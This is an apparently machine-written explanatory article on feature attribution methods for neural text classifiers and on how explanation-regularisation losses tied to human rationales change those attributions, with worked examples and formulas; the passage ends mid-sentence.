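# How training objectives change feature attribution methods in neural text classifiers

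## Text classifiers and the methods that score their input words

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" for a film review or "hateful" for a social media post. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of parameters don't directly show which words led to a given prediction. Feature attribution methods give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score that estimates its contribution to the prediction. Developers use these scores to identify classifiers that predict the correct label by relying on words that should not determine it.

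Researchers have also used attributions in training, by adding a term to the objective that depends on the scores. For example, the term may penalize the model when the scores don't match the words people highlighted. Such terms change the scores, but often only those of some attribution methods, and what a change means depends on how the method works.

A classifier might label the review "slow start but a superb ending" as positive. A person justifying that label might highlight "superb" and "ending". The words a person highlights as the reason for a label are called a rationale. Attributions are plausible to the extent that they match human rationales, and faithful to the extent that they reflect what the model used. If the classifier has learned that reviews containing "but" tend to be positive, and relies on that, high scores for "superb" would be plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully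 Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

Three datasets recur in this research. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 10,662 sentences from film reviews, and its two-class version is called SST-2. IMDb has 50,000 full film reviews. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses a version of IMDb whose reviews average 179 tokens, compared with 19 for SST. HateXplain (Mathew et al., 2021) is a hate speech benchmark that includes annotators' rationales.

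### From tokens to a label

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) describes one pipeline that fits both kinds of classifier in these experiments. The model looks up each token $x_t$ in a learned table to get a vector, called the token's embedding $e_t$. An encoder turns the embeddings into hidden states $h_t$, one per position, which also carry information about the surrounding words. The model then condenses the hidden states into a single vector, and a final layer maps it to a label.

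In the older design the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network, or BiLSTM). An LSTM processes tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from the left and another from the right and joins their outputs at each position. The hidden state at "ending" can therefore contain a good deal about "slow" and "superb". A single attention layer on top decides how much each hidden state counts:

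$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h)),\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\phi$ is a small learned function that scores each hidden state, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The vector $h_\alpha$ is the weighted average of the hidden states. The final layer has weights $\theta$, and $\sigma$ converts its output into a probability.

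The newer design is the transformer encoder, of which BERT is the best-known example. It has no recurrence. Instead it stacks many layers, and in each layer every position has attention weights over all positions. Several sets of weights, the heads, operate in parallel. Leaving out bias terms, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the attention block's output at position $i$ in a form equivalent to

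$$y_i=\mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h x_j\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is now the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^h$ is a learned matrix. The $x_i$ at the front is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales the sum. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, with a residual connection and normalisation of its own. The model places an extra classification token before the text, and the final label depends on that token's vector in the last layer.

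Most experiments on attribution and training use encoders of this sort with 100 million to a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than current chat models.

### Scores from attention weights

Attention weights can serve as attributions with no extra computation. In the BiLSTM, the score of token $t$ is $\alpha_t$. For a transformer, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) takes the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to every position and averages them over the heads. However, attention weights apply to hidden states that already contain information from other words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also calls them a "routing" signal, which does not directly indicate that the model used the information.

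Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer, mix the resulting matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiply through all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A^{l}=0.5\,A^{l}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}$$

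The classification token's row of $R$ holds the scores. In an example with invented numbers, a model has two layers and three positions (the classification token, "superb" and "ending"). In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.8 of its attention on "ending" and 0.2 on "superb". In the first layer, "ending" puts 0.8 on "superb" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. Last-layer attention scores "ending" four times as high as "superb", but rollout ranks "superb" slightly higher. Under rollout, "superb" gets 0.1 directly plus 0.4 × 0.4 through "ending", for a total of 0.26, while "ending" gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The other 0.5 stays with the classification token.

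Whether the result is more faithful varies by model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then blanked out each input token in turn to see how much the prediction changed. The last layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with those effects, and rollout had 0.71. The correlations with input gradients were closer, at 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. On a DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) for SST-2, both correlations with gradients were low, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

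Ferrando and colleagues object that rollout assumes the residual connection has as much influence as attention. Rollout also gives the same scores whichever class is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image transformers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

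Two later methods fix some of this. ALTI, from Ferrando and colleagues, replaces each attention weight with a measure of how close a token's transformed vector lies to the attention block's output, then multiplies these measures across layers as rollout does. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits every hidden state into one vector per input token and carries those vectors separately through all layers, including the feed-forward networks. If it also carries them through the final classification layers, the scores have signs, so the word "slow" can count against the label "positive".

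### Scores from gradients and reference inputs

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input number changes. Write $f$ for the model's score for the label and $x_{jk}$ for the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $j$. The input x gradient score of the token is

$$s_j=\sum_k x_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. Implementations differ in how they reduce the embedding's several hundred products to one number. Ferrando and colleagues use the mean of the products' absolute values or the length of the vector they form, both of which discard the sign.

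The approximation fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input and caused the whole rise. Similarly, if the word "superb" already brings a classifier's output close to its maximum, the word's attribution could be close to zero.

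Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

For text, the baseline can be an all-zero embedding. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

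DeepLIFT reaches a similar total in one backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method, which runs the network on both the real input and a reference input and records the difference in every neuron's activation. For a nonlinear unit with one input, the basic rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. The method then multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, much as derivatives are multiplied, to get a contribution for each input number. On the flat function above, DeepLIFT also gives 1.

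### Scores from removing words

SHAP borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat tokens as the players. If $F$ is the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when it knows only the tokens in $S$, the score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

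A token's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over all orders in which the tokens could be added. For a review containing only "slow" and "superb", the probability of "positive" might be 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with "superb" alone, 0.2 with "slow" alone and 0.8 with both. Adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes after "slow", so its score is 0.5. The same calculation gives "slow" a score of −0.2. The two scores add up to 0.3, the difference between the probability with both words and the probability with neither.

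An average IMDb review has $2^{179}$ subsets of tokens, compared with 64 for a six-token input, which is too many to evaluate, so Lundberg and Lee approximate the scores. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. Deep SHAP, which is faster, passes DeepLIFT-style ratios back through the network.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also deletes words at random and records the model's output on each mutilated text ("slow but superb", "a ending"). It then fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

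$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for texts $z$ that are closer to the original $x$. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the explanation short, and their weights in $g$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. It turned out to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

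These methods can disagree on a very simple function even when they all work correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input with value 1, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

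### What each method can detect

An attribution is local if it uses a single layer and global if it uses all or most layers. (In LIME's full name, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, "local" instead means close to one particular input.) Methods also differ in whether their scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it gives identical scores for any two networks that return the same output on every input, however differently they are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as having this property and DeepLIFT as lacking it. The description of SHAP fits the exact values and Kernel SHAP, but Deep SHAP works through the network's components.

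| Method | What it reads | Scope | Depends only on the input-output function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | One layer's attention weights | Local | No |
| Attention rollout | Every layer's attention weights | Global | No |
| ALTI | Every layer's attention block | Global | No |
| DecompX | Per-token vectors in every layer | Global | No |
| Input x gradient | Gradient at the input | Global | Yes |
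| Integrated gradients | Gradients from baseline to input | Global | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP | Activations on input and reference | Global | No |
| Kernel SHAP, LIME | Outputs on texts with words removed | Global | Yes, apart from sampling noise |

Training can shift a classifier's last-layer attention from "slow" to "superb" without changing the function the classifier computes, because an earlier layer may already have copied the information it needs from one word's position to the other's. Integrated gradients can shift only if the function from embeddings to output changes. This makes them a stricter test of whether the classifier's behavior has changed, but an imperfect one, because gradients also depend on the function at points in embedding space that correspond to no real word. They can therefore change while the label of every real review stays the same.

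### The dispute over attention

Researchers first argued about attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs with one attention layer. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient scores, with an average rank correlation of about 0.4 on SST and IMDb, compared with 0.65 or more when the encoder processed each word on its own. They could also rearrange the weights after training with little effect on the output. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, likewise concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the rearranged weights did not come from a trained model, and that attention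 offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. They added that some of the test cases proved little, since equal weights on every word lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on SST only from 0.831 to 0.822. So they trained whole adversarial models, with a loss that rewarded matching the original's predictions and moving away from its attention. On IMDb, one adversary kept an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different attention. But a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation scored 0.700 with adversarial weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights, so the original weights did contain some information about which words matter. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausible explanations or faithful ones. The adversaries are a difficult problem for claims of faithfulness, because adding a term to the training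 loss changed the explanation while barely changing the predictions.

Training might also make attention more informative. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem was the BiLSTM's hidden states, which mix information from the whole sentence and so no longer represent the word at their position. In 2020 Mohankumar and colleagues, and separately Tutek and Šnajder, added terms to the training objective to keep hidden states distinct, and Jukić and colleagues report that these terms made attention more faithful. Jain and Wallace had also named tying attention weights to rationales that people provide as another promising approach.

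## How an explanation loss acts on a classifier

Tying attributions to human rationales takes one extra term in the training objective. A classifier ordinarily learns by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a classification loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Explanation regularisation minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

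where the explanation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$ measures the distance between the model's attributions and a human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The attribution method inside the explanation loss is the guided attribution. Methods that play no part in training, and serve only to examine the finished model, are non-guided. Joint training means minimising the weighted sum above. Only training requires rationales; at test time the classifier receives the text alone.

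Training can change the parameters in any way that lowers the combined loss. A model might match the rationale by relying more on the highlighted words. It might also change its internal computation so that the guided attribution matches the rationale while its predictions depend on the same words as before. The explanation loss can be the same in both cases.

### Origins

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the method for neural networks in general. They set $A_{nd}=1$ where a person marks feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and added the term

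$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features because they saw no good way to enlarge those of relevant ones. The gradient of a relevant feature should often be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be. They credit Drucker and Le Cun, who showed in 1992 that penalising the size of input gradients can improve generalisation.

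One of their tests used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in training but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55 per cent on the test. When the penalty covered the patches, accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, which is what the same network achieves on normal digits. The penalty had therefore changed the network's behaviour as well as its gradients.

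Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied an explanation loss to the classification of toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Their convolutional network, a model that detects short sequences of words, initially gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic. When they penalised the squared distance between the integrated gradients of identity terms and a target of zero, the probability fell to 0.141, close to the 0.144 for "I am straight". Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.955 to 0.958.

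Attention came next. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, worked on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They supervised the classification token's attention in BERT's last layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

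Here $a_{hi}$ is head $h$'s attention to token $i$, $d_i$ is the target, and $H$ is the number of supervised heads. Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.77 to 90.17 per cent on the original test set, and from 56.83 to 58.42 per cent on HANS, a test set where common shortcuts fail. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy on the original test set fell to 89.50 per cent, so the gain depended on which words the targets marked.

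*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared variants of the explanation loss, using three kinds of guided attribution and six distances, on sentiment and inference tasks. None of the variants significantly improved performance on test texts from the training source, but many improved it on texts from other sources (out-of-domain data).

### Which scores to guide

A guided attribution has to be differentiable and fast enough to compute at every training step. This rules out most methods that rerun the model on altered texts. On newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues measured 2.59 seconds for a LIME explanation and about half a millisecond for a gradient. Integrated gradients require many passes through the model for each text, while input x gradient requires one backward pass. Ferreira and colleagues therefore guided only last-layer attention, attention rollout and input x gradient,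 and used ALTI and DecompX to examine the results.

Researchers who guide attention must also choose which layers and heads to supervise. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) review the options in *BERT, are you paying attention?* and find little consensus. Some researchers supervise every head in every layer, others only the last layer. Stacey and colleagues got better results from supervising the last layer than earlier ones. They then supervised each of its 12 heads in turn, ranked the heads by how much this helped, and found that supervising the best three worked better than supervising all 12. They attribute this to heads having different roles, which uniform supervision disrupts.

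Ferreira and colleagues instead average the heads before computing the loss. That is a looser requirement, since one head can attend to "but" as long as the average still matches the rationale.

### Turning highlights into targets

A rationale is a list of ones and zeros, whereas attention weights are fractions that sum to one. Suppose a person highlights "superb" and "ending" in "slow start but a superb ending". Dividing each value by the number of highlighted words gives "superb" and "ending" a target of 0.5 each and the other four words a target of zero. Some researchers instead apply a softmax to the ones and zeros, which gives the highlighted words 0.29 each and the others 0.11 each.

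The softmax version of the target becomes very weak on long texts. In a 179-token review with two highlighted tokens, it assigns those two tokens together only 3 per cent of the attention, so a model that spreads its attention evenly almost meets the target.

Ferreira and colleagues divide by the number of highlighted tokens. When they guide last-layer attention, they also multiply the model's attention weights by 100 and apply a softmax before comparing them with the target. A raw weight of 0.05 then counts about seven times as much as one of 0.03, so a modest lead in attention can reduce the loss substantially.

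The targets for gradients are usually zeros and ones, and some are hard or impossible to reach. Ferreira and colleagues scale input x gradient scores so that their squares sum to one, so two highlighted words can't both score 1. In a second experiment, with little training data, Liu and Avci gave listed toxic words a target of 1. Integrated gradients sum to the difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1, so two such words in a comment can both reach their targets only if the other words' scores sum to −1 or less.

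The loss need not cover every word. Liu and Avci penalised only the words on their lists. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), who work with images and screenshots, object to pushing everything outside the human annotation towards zero. One of their two penalties applies only if the most influential region lies outside the annotation, and the other limits how much additional regions outside it can add to the prediction.

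Rationales can also come from a word list instead of an annotator. Joshi and colleagues marked every word that appears in two sentiment lexicons and found that this often worked as well out of domain as highlights made for each text. A lexicon costs far less than annotation, but it marks "superb" the same way in every review, regardless of context.

### Measuring the distance

The table compares four distances on the six-word review, with a target of 0.5 each on "superb" and "ending". The first attention pattern puts 0.3 on "superb" and 0.5 on "ending", and the second puts 0.01 on "superb" and 0.79 on "ending". Both put 0.05 on each of the other four words. $R$ is the set of highlighted words, and the values are sums over the words.

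| Distance | Formula | "superb" at 0.3 | "superb" at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\sum_i \lvert a_i-d_i\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Squared error | $\sum_i (a_i-d_i)^2$ | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i d_i\log(d_i/a_i)$ | 0.26 | 1.73 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i\in R}\big(\min(a_i/\max_{j\notin R}a_j-1,\,0)\big)^2$ | 0 | 0.64 |

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, rises steeply when a highlighted word gets almost no attention. Order loss is zero when every highlighted word outscores every unhighlighted word, however small the margin. Order loss therefore suits noisy rationales, in which some highlighted words matter little.

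On sentiment, Joshi and colleagues had the most success with absolute error. With input x gradient as the guided attribution, models trained on SST averaged 95.5 per cent accuracy on long film reviews with absolute error, 90.0 with squared error, 84.5 with order loss and 89.8 without an explanation loss. Each average covers only three runs, and the standard deviation was 6.8 points without an explanation loss and 10.2 with order loss. On the inference task, no distance measure was consistently best.

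Joshi and colleagues suggest that order loss is too lenient and that most of the other distances punish any deviation from the rationale too heavily. The second explanation doesn't fit squared error well, because their scores lie between 0 and 1, where squared error is never larger than absolute error. They also tested the Huber loss, a hybrid of squared and absolute error, but for scores in this range their version always equals half the squared error. Using it is therefore equivalent to halving $\lambda$, so the difference between Huber loss and squared error on long film reviews (91.8 against 90.0 per cent) can reflect only that change and chance.

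Other comparisons led to different conclusions. Stacey and colleagues preferred squared error to KL divergence, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found no distance measure that generally outperformed the others.

### Setting the weight

Published values of $\lambda$ differ by orders of magnitude. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. Liu and Avci tried powers of ten up to $10^8$ and settled on $10^6$ for identity terms. Stacey and colleagues searched values from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type.

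These numbers are a poor measure of the strength of the guidance because the explanation losses have different scales. Two sets of attention weights that each sum to one differ by at most 2 in total. A loss that averages this difference over tokens can't exceed about 0.11 for a 19-token sentence or 0.011 for a 179-token review. Stacey and colleagues sum over tokens instead of averaging, so a $\lambda$ of 1 has a far larger effect in their objective than in one that averages.

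Researchers usually choose a weight like $\lambda$ by testing values on held-out validation data. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the validation texts contain the same misleading pattern as the training texts, since a model that relies on the pattern will score well on both. They recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two loss terms are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

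Ferreira and colleagues tried settings of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Choosing by cross-entropy favours models whose explanation loss interferes little with classification, even if their attributions remain far from the rationales.

### Constrained training

Constrained training replaces the weight with a limit $b$ on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

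Gradient descent can't handle the condition directly. The Lagrangian method moves it into the objective with a multiplier $\mu$, which changes during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\mu\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)-b\big)$$

If the explanation loss is above $b$, a larger $\mu$ always increases the expression without limit, so only parameters that meet the condition can be a solution. In practice the two updates alternate:

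$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}-b)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta'\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}\big)$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are step sizes. The multiplier grows while the explanation loss exceeds the limit and shrinks once the loss is below it. Joint training is the special case where $\eta$ is zero and $\mu$ stays at its starting value.

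Some constrained problems have a solution that no penalty weight $\lambda$ can reproduce. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show this in *Position* with a simple example: minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.87. Minimising $\cos x+c\,\sin x$ instead, with $c$ in the role of $\lambda$, doesn't give $\pi/6$ for any value of $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is lower than it needs to be and the cosine is at its highest.

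This can happen because neither the problem nor neural network training is convex. It need not always happen, though. On movie reviews, Ferreira and colleagues could also reduce the explanation loss to its limit by making $\lambda$ large enough.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences. Matching a rationale looks more like a soft preference. Ross and colleagues rejected hard constraints because human annotations may be imprecise. Ferreira and colleagues wanted to see what happens to a classifier when its guided attributions match rationales about as well as they can.

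To find that point, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone. They used the average of the lowest validation losses as the limit for validation data, which was 0.031 for both last-layer attention and rollout, and 0.35 for input x gradient. Among the models whose explanation loss was less than 1.1 times that limit, they kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Guiding input x gradient this way was unstable, and only about one run in three lowered both losses.

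### Why guiding gradients needs second derivatives

An explanation loss on attention weights can be minimized with ordinary backpropagation. A loss on gradient scores requires differentiating a second time, because those scores are already derivatives.

A classifier with one word, one weight and the output $f=\sigma(we)$ is enough to show this. Its gradient with respect to the embedding is $g=w\,\sigma'(we)$. If the explanation loss is $g^2$, training needs to know how it changes with $w$:

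$$\frac{\partial g^2}{\partial w}=2g\,\big(\sigma'(we)+we\,\sigma''(we)\big)$$

The $\sigma''$ is a second derivative. In a full network, the corresponding terms are $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, which describe how each parameter affects the output's sensitivity to each input number. Software computes them by recording the backward pass and backpropagating through it.

Using integrated gradients in the explanation loss makes training much slower. Liu and Avci's network trained in one minute on cross-entropy alone, but took 30 minutes when the explanation loss used 50 points between the baseline and the input, and six minutes with ten points. They also stopped the explanation loss from updating the word embeddings directly, partly because the second derivatives for the embedding table were slow to compute. The embeddings still adapted indirectly, through the classification loss.

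### Two models that compute the same function

Two tiny models show why the choice of guided attribution matters. Each reads two words, whose embeddings are the single numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$, and outputs a score that is positive for a favourable review. Model A leaves the embeddings as they are and attends equally to both. Model B mixes both words into the first hidden state and then attends only to that state.

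| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | $e_1$ and $e_2$ | $0.5e_1+0.5e_2$ and $e_2$ |
| Last-layer attention | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Output | $0.5e_1+0.5e_2$ | $0.5e_1+0.5e_2$ |
| Attention rollout | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Input x gradient | $(0.5e_1,\ 0.5e_2)$ | $(0.5e_1,\ 0.5e_2)$ |

The models have no residual connections, so rollout multiplies the mixing weights of the two layers. In model B, the first and second words each get 1 × 0.5 through the first state.

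Suppose the two words are "superb" ($e_1=2$) and "slow" ($e_2=-1$), and a person highlights "superb", so the target is (1, 0). Both models output 0.5. The absolute error of last-layer attention is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, although "slow" lowers the score by the same amount in both. In both models, rollout has an error of 1, and the input × gradient scores are 1 for "superb" and −0.5 for "slow".

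A third model, C, would attend only to "superb" and leave the hidden states unmixed. Its output is $e_1$, so "slow" no longer has any effect, as explanation regularisation intends. Models B and C both have a perfect explanation loss on last-layer attention, so only the classification loss distinguishes them in joint training. If "slow" helps to predict the labels, joint training favours model B. Because a model can satisfy the explanation loss while still using other words, people can also train a model's attributions to mislead.

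A loss on last-layer attention can fall to zero while the function the model computes stays the same, whereas a loss on gradients can fall only if that function changes. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the chain rule, under which the derivative of the output with respect to the input is the same whatever intermediate steps the model uses to compute that function.

In a real transformer, a loss on last-layer attention also affects the layers below, because attention weights depend on the hidden states that enter the layer. When Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads in the last layer, the share of attention going to the first of the two sentences also rose in the layer below, from 31.1 to 54.8 per cent. But the loss sets no target for the lower layers, so they can still mix words as they do in model B. Ferreira and colleagues show that the derivative of rollout contains an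 extra term, which carries the gradient from each layer's rollout scores to those of the layer below. A loss on rollout therefore acts directly on the attention weights of every layer.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee for gradients covers the function from embeddings to output, but training can also change the embeddings. If training adds 1 to every embedding in model A and subtracts 1 from the output, all predictions stay the same. However, "superb" now has an embedding of 3 and "slow" an embedding of 0, so their input x gradient scores become 1.5 and 0. "Slow" appears irrelevant, although replacing it with another word would change the output exactly as before. A single shift can hide only the words whose embeddings were −1, so this method is less general than the one in model B.

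Gradients also depend on the function at points that match no real word, so training could make the output flat around each real embedding and steep in between. The gradient at every real embedding would then be zero, while the predictions stayed the same. A loss on integrated gradients is harder to satisfy this way, because integrated gradients also include the gradients in the steep regions.

Rollout offers a weaker guarantee than gradients, even in principle. It combines attention weights but leaves out the feed-forward layers and the value vectors, the transformed hidden states that those weights multiply. Suppose a variant of model A attends to "superb" with weight 0.99 and to "slow" with weight 0.01, but multiplies the first word's value by 0.505 and the second's by 50. The output is still $0.5e_1+0.5e_2$, yet rollout now matches the target almost exactly. A real transformer applies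 the same value matrix at every position, but that matrix can amplify some directions of the hidden states more than others.

ALTI and DecompX fill some of these gaps, but both are too slow or need too much memory to use for guidance. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't run them on long reviews even after training. On shorter texts, they can serve as non-guided attributions to check whether a model that satisfies a loss on rollout has changed anywhere else.

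## How a change in attributions is measured

An explanation loss trains the guided attribution to match rationales, so a better match after training shows only that the loss fell. A better match on new texts doesn't show that the classifier relies on the highlighted words either, because it can learn which words people tend to highlight without using them to choose its label. According to Ferreira and colleagues, earlier analyses had concentrated on guided attributions. They consider a change in guided attributions necessary but not sufficient evidence that a classifier relies more on the highlighted words, so they also look for a change in non-guided attributions.

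A non-guided method is useful only if it can detect what the guided one misses. If the loss guided last-layer attention, input x gradient is a good check because it depends on the whole function from embeddings to output. Attention rollout and ALTI are weaker checks because both compute a product that includes the last layer's attention. Their scores can shift somewhat even if nothing changes in the layers below, so a small shift is weak evidence.

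Non-guided methods can also be wrong about the model. Researchers therefore combine several kinds of measurement, some of which don't use attributions at all.

### Matching human rationales

Plausibility metrics treat the rationale as the correct answer and measure how highly a method ranks the highlighted tokens. The most common one is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of pairs, each with one highlighted and one unhighlighted token, in which the highlighted token has the higher score. Suppose a five-token text has highlighted tokens with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, and other tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The 0.4 is higher than all three of the other tokens' scores, and the 0.1 is higher than only the 0.05. The highlighted token therefore has the higher score in 4 of the 6 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Random scores give an AUC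 of 0.5 on average, and an AUC below 0.5 means the method tends to rank highlighted tokens below the rest.

Average precision is calculated by finding, at each highlighted token in the ranking, the share of tokens up to and including it that are highlighted, and then averaging these shares. In the example, the highlighted tokens rank first and fourth, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Recall at k is the share of highlighted tokens that appear among the top k. In the example, it is 0.5 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 4.

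Ferreira and colleagues report all three, because AUC can look too favourable when people highlight only a small part of a text. In a 100-token review with two highlighted tokens, a method might rank them tenth and eleventh. Its AUC would be 0.91, since each highlighted token ranks above 89 of the 98 unhighlighted ones. Its average precision would be only 0.14, and its recall at 2 would be zero because the top few tokens include none of the highlighted ones.

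All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Raising the 0.4 in the example to 0.9 changes none of them, but it would change an explanation loss based on absolute error, so the loss can fall while AUC stays the same.

Human rationales can also be incomplete. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales into a benchmark. In one of them, Movie Reviews, the original annotators did not necessarily mark every phrase that supported the label, so a method loses points if it gives a high score to a relevant phrase they skipped. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete highlights for part of the data to reduce this problem.

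### Deleting words

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually delete words and see how the prediction changes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues define

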